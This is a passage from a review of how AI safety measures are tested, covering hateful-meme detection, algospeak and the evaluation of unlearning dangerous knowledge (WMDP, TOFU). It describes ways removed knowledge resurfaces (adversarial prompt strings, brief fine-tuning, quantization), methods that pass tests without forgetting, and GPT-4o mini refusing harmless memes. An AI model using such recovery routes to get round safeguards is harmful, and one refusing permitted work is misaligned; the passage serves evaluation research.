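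Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, encountered this problem with requests about photographs. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but not if the food has spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless either way. Their test used groups of four such combinations, one of them unsafe. A classifier that reads only the picture or only the request can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups. A classifier that used the internal activity of a model processing both together did so in 95.8% of groups. But when the model processed the picture and the request separately and the classifier received both results, the classifier still succeeded in 93.0%, so a high score on this test is little evidence that the model itself has combined the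 picture with the request.

They also found shortcuts in five public safety benchmarks, not including Hateful Memes. When they paired harmless and harmful requests with the same photograph, a classifier given only the text ranked the harmful request higher about 96% of the time, because the wording was enough to tell the two apart.

### The dataset and its first scores

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed memes containing slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture, and rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. The test set, a tenth of the total, has the following make-up.

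| Type of meme | Share of test set |
|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% |
| Hateful in at least one part alone | 10% |
| Harmless because of a changed caption | 20% |
| Harmless because of a changed picture | 20% |
| Other harmless memes | 10% |

A detector that perfectly recognised parts that are hateful alone, and nothing else, would be 60% accurate, because it would catch the 10% and correctly pass the 50% that are harmless. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

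In 2020, a classifier that used only the text was right 62.8% of the time, and averaging separate scores for text and picture gave 63.2%. The best model, which had trained on pictures together with their captions, reached 69.5%. Non-experts with some training reached 84.7%. Annotators often disagreed about what counts as hateful, so even a perfect reader wouldn't match every label.

A competition that year brought some progress. The winning entry ranked a random hateful meme above a random harmless one 84.5% of the time on a new test set, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners*. DrivenData's *Hateful Memes* reports that the top five entries had accuracies of 70 to 75%.

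### Where current models stand

Specially trained models have since come close to the human score. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which classified 63.4% of the memes correctly. Training it only on the correct labels raised this to 75.6%. When it was first taught background knowledge about the training memes, using explanations based on Wikipedia, it reached 81.9%, and further training on memes it was unsure about raised this to 83.5%. The dataset has more than one test set, so the comparison with the 84.7% for people is approximate.

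Background knowledge evidently helps, since many memes refer to historical events or public figures. But the explanations also covered how picture and text work together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the references rather than learning to combine the parts.

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two abilities in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*. Their benchmark, MuPHI, contains 1,630 artificial memes that readers can understand without knowing an old television show or a politician. The harmless versions keep the picture and replace the text with a positive phrase. The score is *macro-F1*, which combines missed cases and false alarms for both harmful and harmless memes. Guessing scores about 50, and a perfect result is 100.

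OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on MuPHI and 71.7 on Hateful Memes, without special training for either. In a MuPHI test, it recognised 35 of the 48 harmful memes and correctly passed 43 of the 48 harmless ones. Six open models scored only 46 to 67 on MuPHI. They caught at least 87% of the harmful memes but correctly passed fewer than half of the harmless ones, so much of their high detection rate came from flagging most memes, harmful or not.

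The open models usually described the picture and the text correctly. One model, for example, accurately described a picture of a machine producing hundred-dollar bills and the text "look like a million bucks", but it treated the text as an ordinary idiom and missed the reference to counterfeiting. Whether this meme is harmful or just a joke is debatable, which is a problem for any benchmark of this kind. Telling the open models to describe each part before considering the combination raised their average score by 17.5 points. The same instruction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 81.1 to 77.7, mainly because it missed more harmful memes.

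Confounders, which are harmless near-copies of harmful memes, make the test stricter because a detector must classify both versions correctly. The open models did this for at most 35% of MuPHI pairs and 25% of Hateful Memes pairs. A detector can have a respectable average score and still fail most of these pairs. The same kind of comparison can help test a model after a developer has removed a concept from it.

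*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) offers more evidence that models often detect the parts without connecting them. Its benchmark uses pairs of examples that differ in a single word of the request or a single region of the picture. Models that wrongly judged a picture safe usually answered correctly when asked about the dangerous detail. Making the relevant parts of the picture influence the model's later processing more strongly corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards. In many of these cases, the information was available to the model but had too little effect on the verdict.

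Training on one collection of memes doesn't necessarily help with another. After training on MuPHI, one model scored 91.6 on MuPHI but only 58.7 on Hateful Memes. It may have learned to recognise the positive phrases that mark the harmless versions of MuPHI's memes. Similarly, the classifier in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could identify harmful requests without the photograph.

Results also vary widely between general-purpose models. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading models from the spring of 2026 on 354 memes from a different dataset, HarMeme. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% correctly, while Kimi K2.6 was barely better than chance at separating harmful memes from harmless ones. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what the best systems can now do.

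### A filter that reacted to one part

Xu and colleagues left commercial models out of their comparison because safety filters might block answers about the most harmful memes. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) looked for this problem in GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI made the default for free ChatGPT users in 2024. They sent it 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training data and asked it to consider the picture, the text and the two together before judging each one. Of the 487 memes with usable results, the model refused to discuss 144.

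To find out what had caused each refusal, the researchers sent the picture again without the caption. The model still refused 72 of the pictures, including a popular, harmless meme format with a photograph of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. It discussed the other 72, so the researchers attributed those 72 original refusals to the captions. One of the captioned pictures in this second group was a harmless meme about how Indians had changed since independence in 1947.

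Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that separate filters for pictures and text stop the model before it can consider the whole meme. The evidence for the picture filter is fairly good, since the picture alone was enough to cause a refusal, although a rule about identifying real people might explain some cases. The evidence for the text filter is much weaker because the researchers never sent the text alone. If the model refused a meme because of the combination, it would still accept the picture alone, and the researchers would count the refusal as a reaction to the text. The even split between pictures and text therefore doesn't establish that two separate filters exist.

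The model also raised many false alarms. Of the 217 memes it flagged as hateful, 104 were harmless. In some of these, it read a stereotype into a picture that didn't contain one, or mistook satire for an attack. It missed only 12 hateful memes. These counts are hard to interpret, because the researchers say they exclude refusals, but the full table adds up to 487, the total with refusals included.

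A platform that used such a model would also have to decide how to handle its refusals. Treating them as flags would block harmless memes like the one about India, but treating them as approvals would let through anything hateful enough to trigger the filter.

False alarms are a bigger problem on a real platform than in a balanced test, because most posts are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 memes were harmful and a detector performed as GPT-5.5 did on the 96 MuPHI memes, it would catch about 73 of the harmful memes and flag about 1,030 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about one in 15 flagged memes would be harmful. These estimates come from a small test, so the real error rates could be quite different, but a detector with an accuracy of around 80% shouldn't remove posts without a human check.

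### Escaping detection and staying understandable

Text without a picture can also hide its meaning from a detector, as algospeak does. Heavier alteration makes a message harder to detect but also harder to understand, a trade-off that Fillies, Robertson and Hancock express as a formula in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. If U is the share of readers who understand a message and D is the probability that a detector flags it, the share the message reaches is roughly

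U × (1 − D).

With some invented numbers, the trade-off could look like this.

| Wording | Readers who understand (U) | Chance of being flagged (D) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Lightly altered | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Heavily altered | 20% | 10% | 18% |

In this example, the moderator gains most by catching more of the lightly altered posts. If the detector flagged 80% of them instead of 50%, they would reach only 16% of readers. Heavily altered posts would still go undetected, but most people wouldn't understand them.

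The experiment's 700 altered examples came from 20 short English sentences with false claims about COVID-19. A language model identified the words that contributed most to each sentence's classification as misinformation. A researcher then altered one to five of these words, using seven kinds of alteration. The seven language models were asked whether each version contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to recover the original words.

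As more words were altered, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and understanding fell significantly in 33. The two often declined together, but sometimes a model recovered the original words and no longer flagged the sentence, or flagged a sentence it couldn't decode. A company therefore can't assume that a model able to explain a disguised post will also catch it.

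The results support the trade-off only for language models, which the study used throughout in place of human readers. People in the same community may understand alterations that a model can't interpret, as the newcomers on Instagram seem to have done with the more unusual spellings. The researchers expect the point at which most readers lose the meaning to depend on how much background those readers share. An experiment with people could measure this directly.

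The test of understanding was also strict, since a model had to restore the altered words almost exactly. A reader who guesses "died" instead of "was killed" has still understood most of the sentence. Because the researchers altered the most revealing words first, detection may have fallen faster than it would if people chose the alterations themselves. The experiment covered only one subject, so it can't show whether the same pattern holds for hate speech or drug sales.

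### Describing how meanings are hidden

A list of known coded terms goes out of date when people invent new ones. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Beyond Surface Forms* with a taxonomy that sorts coded expressions by how a reader recovers the meaning, rather than by subject or purpose. It has 11 broad classes and 33 narrower ones, ranging from changed spellings to euphemisms such as "passed away". They expect that new expressions will often use familiar methods or combine them in new ways. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in their data, 257 combined at least two methods.

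They tested the taxonomy on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators judged that 44.8% of the posts contained coded language. Three language models received either no taxonomy, one of four older ones or the new one in their instructions. The table gives the percentage of posts each model classified correctly.

| Model | No taxonomy | Best older taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
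| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.8 |

The new taxonomy improved detection with all three models, but only by about one percentage point for Sonnet. Two of the older taxonomies made all three models less accurate than they were without a taxonomy, which suggests that an incomplete taxonomy can cause a model to miss methods it would otherwise detect.

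Most of the improvement came from finding more coded posts. GPT-5.4 found 77.2% of them, up from 66.0% with the best older taxonomy, but it also wrongly flagged 10.0% of ordinary posts, up from 7.6%. In this dataset, that means about 100 more coded posts found and about 27 more false alarms. The trade-off would be less favourable on a real platform, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with likely coded terms in the dataset.

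The taxonomy also raised accuracy on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews that another team had collected and labelled, although nobody had adapted it to Chinese. The gains over the best older taxonomy were 3.6 points for GPT-5.4, 3.8 for Sonnet and 1.0 for DeepSeek. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from fitting the categories to the English posts.

The models in these tests only had to detect coded language in posts, not judge whether the posts were harmful. Someone who writes "passed away" may be mourning a parent, and many creators disguise words in posts about health or abuse because they fear the posts will be removed by mistake. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend using the taxonomy as a first step, after which people or other software would assess the context and intent of the posts it finds. Their experiments also covered only text, so a caption like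 "Love the way you smell today" would pass as ordinary language even if a picture of a skunk made it an insult.

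## How should the removal of a dangerous capability be tested?

After researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, a low test score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer answers questions in the form the test uses. Tests of hateful-meme detectors have a similar problem, and harmless near-copies of the memes help to show whether a detector responds to the combination of image and text or to only one part of it.

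Most tests of unlearning use two sets of questions. The *forget set* covers what the model should no longer know, and the *retain set* covers what it should still know. A method succeeds if it lowers the score on the forget set and leaves the score on the retain set unchanged. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found this design in 82% of 72 papers on unlearning from 2024. Two benchmarks, TOFU (about 200 invented authors) and WMDP (about dangerous knowledge), accounted for 31% of the papers.

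### What WMDP's questions stand in for

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues, introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four options per question. Publishing questions about truly dangerous knowledge would help the people the test is meant to stop, so the questions cover knowledge close to it. They concern precursors, such as research that comes before a dangerous step, neighbouring topics, and components that are of limited use alone. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the project cost more than $200,000. The original version had 4,157 questions, and the current one has 3,668, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). More than half of the current questions are about cybersecurity.

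Li and colleagues checked the substitution with 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence for the substitution in biology, but they didn't report a similar check for the other two subjects. Some public questions also seem far removed from weapons. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues reproduce one that asks which animal researchers used in a study of chronic kidney failure.

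Li and colleagues consider a low score on WMDP more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. But WMDP tests only for the knowledge itself, so a model with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order.

### What a fall to chance shows

A model that guesses gets 25% of four-option questions right. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

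score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

Li and colleagues' unlearning method, CUT, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text toward that of a novice. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from 54% to about 6%. Its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, about what random guessing would score. On the retain set, a broad test of academic knowledge called MMLU, its score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

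A fall like this shows that the model no longer favours the right letter when asked in this format. The test can expose a failed method, such as one that leaves the score at 60%, but a low score doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered the same model's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing any weights. It only redirects the model's internal activity as it answers, so everything the model had learned was still in them.

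The formula also assumes that a model answers only from knowledge or by luck. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The formula would count this as knowing 28% of the answers, although the rule involves no biology. A model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it recognises them, so a score far below 25% is not a sign of especially thorough forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) nevertheless treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting.

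Chance accuracy, 25%, may not be the right target. WMDP comes with a collection of texts for researchers to use in unlearning, and *SHRED* (2026) reports a check of whether these texts contain the answers. At least one word of seven or more characters from the correct answer appeared somewhere in the texts for 92.9% of the biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidences, and the check may have missed real matches that involved only shorter words. A model retrained without these texts could probably answer many of the questions from what it learned elsewhere. If so, an edited model should be compared with that retrained model rather than with chance.

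Despite these problems, researchers still use WMDP. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) relies on it and on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Researchers keep using the old model because the published results for other methods come from it. Sharing a model makes methods easier to compare, but the results are weak evidence of how those methods would work on the much larger models that companies now release. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that the field has no unified standard for evaluation, which makes it hard to compare studies directly.

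### Passing the test without forgetting

Thaker and colleagues show that a method can do well on these tests without removing anything. In TOFU, nearly every question or its answer contains an author's full name. They built a filter that searches for names on the forget list and, when it finds one, replaces the model's answer with an apology. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget set and left the retain set untouched. It missed one case that contained only a last name, and it would probably miss nicknames too.

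Another method, ECO, corrupts a prompt whenever a classifier labels its question as part of the forget set. The testing software names the subject before each question, and the harmless subjects often contain the word "college", as in "college biology", while WMDP's subjects don't. The classifier had learned to rely on this word. Without the subject line, its accuracy was only 37%, which is worse than guessing. Some researchers using another benchmark reported success on the same questions they had used for training.

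Many methods also perform poorly when a prompt combines material from both sets. Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that often appears in the unlearning texts. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions than on the originals. After unlearning with RMU, the main baseline method for WMDP, the model's accuracy fell by 28 points, nearly to chance. It had apparently learned to react to the term regardless of the question's subject.

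In a similar test with TOFU, a single prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. A control model trained without the forgotten author made up an answer about that author and answered correctly about the retained one. One unlearned model refused to answer either question, while the model unlearned with ECO answered both correctly. Gradient ascent, which looks weaker in the standard test, was more stable.

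The usual retain score can also hide damage. After RMU, the model's overall MMLU score fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. These two subjects are the closest to the knowledge being removed, as wine glasses were when cups were erased from image generators. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a model can lose one completely and its average will hardly change.

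### Did the test find the knowledge or supply it?

A tester who suspects a model still has the removed knowledge can try to recover it. Li and colleagues used a program that searches for text that gets around a model's safeguards. It made the original model answer in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it got only gibberish from the model treated with the unlearning method CUT. They took this as a sign of robust forgetting, but they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

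Later evidence was less favourable. In an experiment cited by Feng and colleagues, a model scored 29.9% on the biology questions after unlearning with RMU. After a little more training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

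Feng and colleagues warn, however, that training can raise a score without restoring any removed knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. It then did significantly better on questions about the others, whom it had never encountered, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written. The researchers had generated the multiple-choice versions themselves, so the flaw may be in those versions and not in TOFU. Such shortcuts are unlikely to explain the whole rise to 62.4% on WMDP, because even the rule of picking the longest answer scores only 46%.

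A prompt can add information too. Some search programs look for a string of text that makes a model answer correctly when someone puts it before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate how much a string of 100 tokens could hold if each token comes from a vocabulary of 32,000:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain all the answers. This is only an upper limit. The program used fewer than ten questions to find the string, so it had no obvious way to include the answers to the rest.

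Their experiment with a model that had not been through unlearning is more convincing. They trained a copy of the model on the test questions and used that copy to find a string that raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers, or it may have helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge. Either way, a similar rise after unlearning doesn't prove that the unlearning failed.

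The answer format can matter just as much. With one such string, a model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions, but its accuracy was only 26.3% when the researchers scored the text of its answers. In another comparison, NPO made a model less likely than the original to choose the right letter but more likely to write the right answer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several formats side by side and limiting how much information a test may add.

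Some tests add almost no information to the model. Qian and colleagues stored the weights of edited models at lower precision, as people often do to save memory. On Llama 3.1 8B, this restored 86% of the answers to direct questions that gradient ascent had suppressed, but only 4% of those that PALU had suppressed. Rounding the weights can't add new facts, so they must still have contained what the model needed to give the restored answers.

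### What developers and institutes have reported

In 2025, several leading developers warned that their models might soon help people make weapons. O'Brien and colleagues quote Google DeepMind, which thought revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could, within months, reach the company's threshold for helping novices. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help to people with basic scientific training, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Several developers also mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, how they had removed it, or how they had tested the result.

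O'Brien and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI, describe their own tests in much more detail. They removed every WMDP biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another test, with 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, corrected for length, so it couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored at chance on this stricter test.

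They also trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The unfiltered models that had received circuit breaking quickly regained the biology knowledge, but the filtered models didn't improve. Both kinds of model saw the same harmless text, so the difference is strong evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place and filtering had kept most of it out.

Another of their experiments shows that a test score can mislead. The researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting them to do even worse on the test, but the models often did better. The researchers suspect the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions.

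The filter and the test also draw on the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from the texts that come with WMDP, and Li and colleagues had collected those texts from the papers behind the biology questions. Such a filter should do particularly well on WMDP, so the results may overstate how much other dangerous knowledge it removes. The models were also small, and the tests didn't cover whether a model could use tools to carry out a project.

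### An average that hides the weak spot

Even a good set of prompts can give a misleading result if the tester reports only an average. Suppose that 90% of test prompts use the target's usual name and return it 3% of the time. The other 10% describe the target without naming it and return it 60% of the time. The average is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 60% = 8.7%.

Out of 1,000 prompts, the 900 with the name return the target 27 times and the 100 descriptions return it 60 times. More than two thirds of the failures come from a tenth of the prompts. The overall failure rate of 8.7% doesn't show that a description works more often than not. If attempts are independent, someone who tries three descriptions has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

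The average also depends on the mix of prompts the tester chooses. If named prompts made up 99% of the test, the same model would average 3.6%. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting each kind of prompt separately, but they then need enough prompts of each kind. If none of 100 descriptions produces the erased concept, the true rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would pass this test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

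### How far the comparison with platforms goes

A platform that counts only uses of a banned word can make the same mistake. On Instagram, use of the restricted tags fell while altered spellings spread. Similarly, an image generator stopped drawing birds for the prompt "bird" but still drew red ones. A test that checks only the original word can therefore suggest that a subject has been removed when it is still present.

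However, the subject survives for different reasons on Instagram and in a model. On Instagram, people invented the new spellings and readers supplied the meaning, so a tag could work even if it looked like nonsense to everyone else. A model has to supply the content itself. An unusual spelling may get a question about a removed subject, such as virology, past a filter, but the model can answer only if it still has the knowledge, can derive it or finds it in the prompt.

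For this reason, the comparison fits filters around a model much better than it fits changes to the model's weights. A filter has to recognise wording, and users can keep inventing new wording. Removing a capability from the weights could in principle be more lasting, because the weights don't change after release unless someone trains the model further.

Platforms and developers of dangerous models also need different measures of success. A platform's word ban can do some good if fewer people come across harmful posts by chance, so an average across users is a useful measure. For knowledge about weapons, one complete and correct answer may be enough for the person who wants it, so the weakest point matters most.

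### What a fuller test would include

Researchers have proposed most of the parts of a better test. Some, such as prompts for subtypes and combinations, come from work on image generators, and others, such as the multi-step questions that follow from the idea of deep unlearning, come from work on language models. The table shows what each part could detect and what it would require.

| Test | What it can detect | Main cost |
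|---|---|---|
| Subtypes, descriptions and combinations | Residual knowledge that the usual name no longer reaches, and possible recomposition | Many more prompts, and a decision about what belongs to the target |
| Questions that take several steps | Residual knowledge, and facts that the model can deduce | Reliable chains of facts and several types of question |
| Several answer formats, with some questions kept secret | Methods that fit the test instead of removing the knowledge | More grading, especially of written answers |
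| Further training on harmless text | Residual knowledge | Access to the weights and some computing power |
| Relevant passages in the prompt | Reintroduction | New questions with matching passages |
| A retrained control | Whether the target came from residual knowledge or another source | A training run for each target |
| Harmless near-copies | Blocking that reacts only to surface features | Carefully written pairs |
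| Separate scores for neighbouring subjects | Damage to other abilities | More tests, and no simple overall score |

No single test is enough. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with image generators, erasure methods that withstood one way of helping the model produce the erased concept sometimes failed against another. But a tester can start with the easiest tests and stop if the model fails one. If the model still answers direct questions about the dangerous subject, the tester doesn't need a retrained control to show that removal failed.

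The control is usually the most expensive part of the test. Thaker and colleagues suggest studying facts that a model learned only during fine-tuning, as in TOFU, because repeating that stage without the forgotten facts is fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can study unlearning without paying for the original training. Neither option gives a developer a control for its own largest model, though a smaller version of that model could provide some evidence.

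Even a control can't establish that a model is safe. If the edited model and the control give the same dangerous answer, the edited model is still dangerous, however well the unlearning worked. Bogen and colleagues put the term "gold standard" in quotation marks when they apply it to retraining.

Thaker and colleagues also want researchers to specify a *threat model*, a description of whom the method should stop and what that person can do, such as whether they can download the weights, train the model further or ask unlimited questions. A company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers train the model has less reason to worry about the further-training test. It still has to test what the model can do with passages in the prompt if users can upload documents or the model can search the web.

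### One safeguard among several

Li and colleagues argue that even imperfect removal can be useful as one of several measures. If a user gets a model to ignore its rules, the model can reveal less if most of its dangerous knowledge has been removed. The company can also offer the unedited model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, who need that knowledge for legitimate work. Bogen and colleagues are sceptical that unlearning will ever ensure full legal compliance, but they think it may offer limited benefits and suggest that policymakers consider what counts as a reasonable effort.

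The combined protection from several safeguards depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose removal fails for 10% of dangerous requests and an output filter also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests succeed. If the same unusual descriptions get past both, 10% succeed and the filter adds nothing. Developers therefore need to test the safeguards together and against attackers who combine methods, as O'Brien and colleagues did with data filtering and circuit breaking.

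This defence is much weaker for models whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the other safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT doesn't stop people from teaching an open model the hazardous material again. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted such retraining for much longer, but they point out that someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training material to be harder than running the training, given what it cost to make WMDP, though they don't know how much effort a truly dangerous collection would take.

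Removal can still make misuse slower and more expensive, which may be enough to stop people with little skill or money. A developer who plans to publish the weights should test the model without outside filters, with relevant documents in the prompt and after further training, because a determined user could create all of these conditions. If the testers fail to recover the capability, their result is only a lower limit on what is possible, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, because someone else may find a better attack after the model is public.
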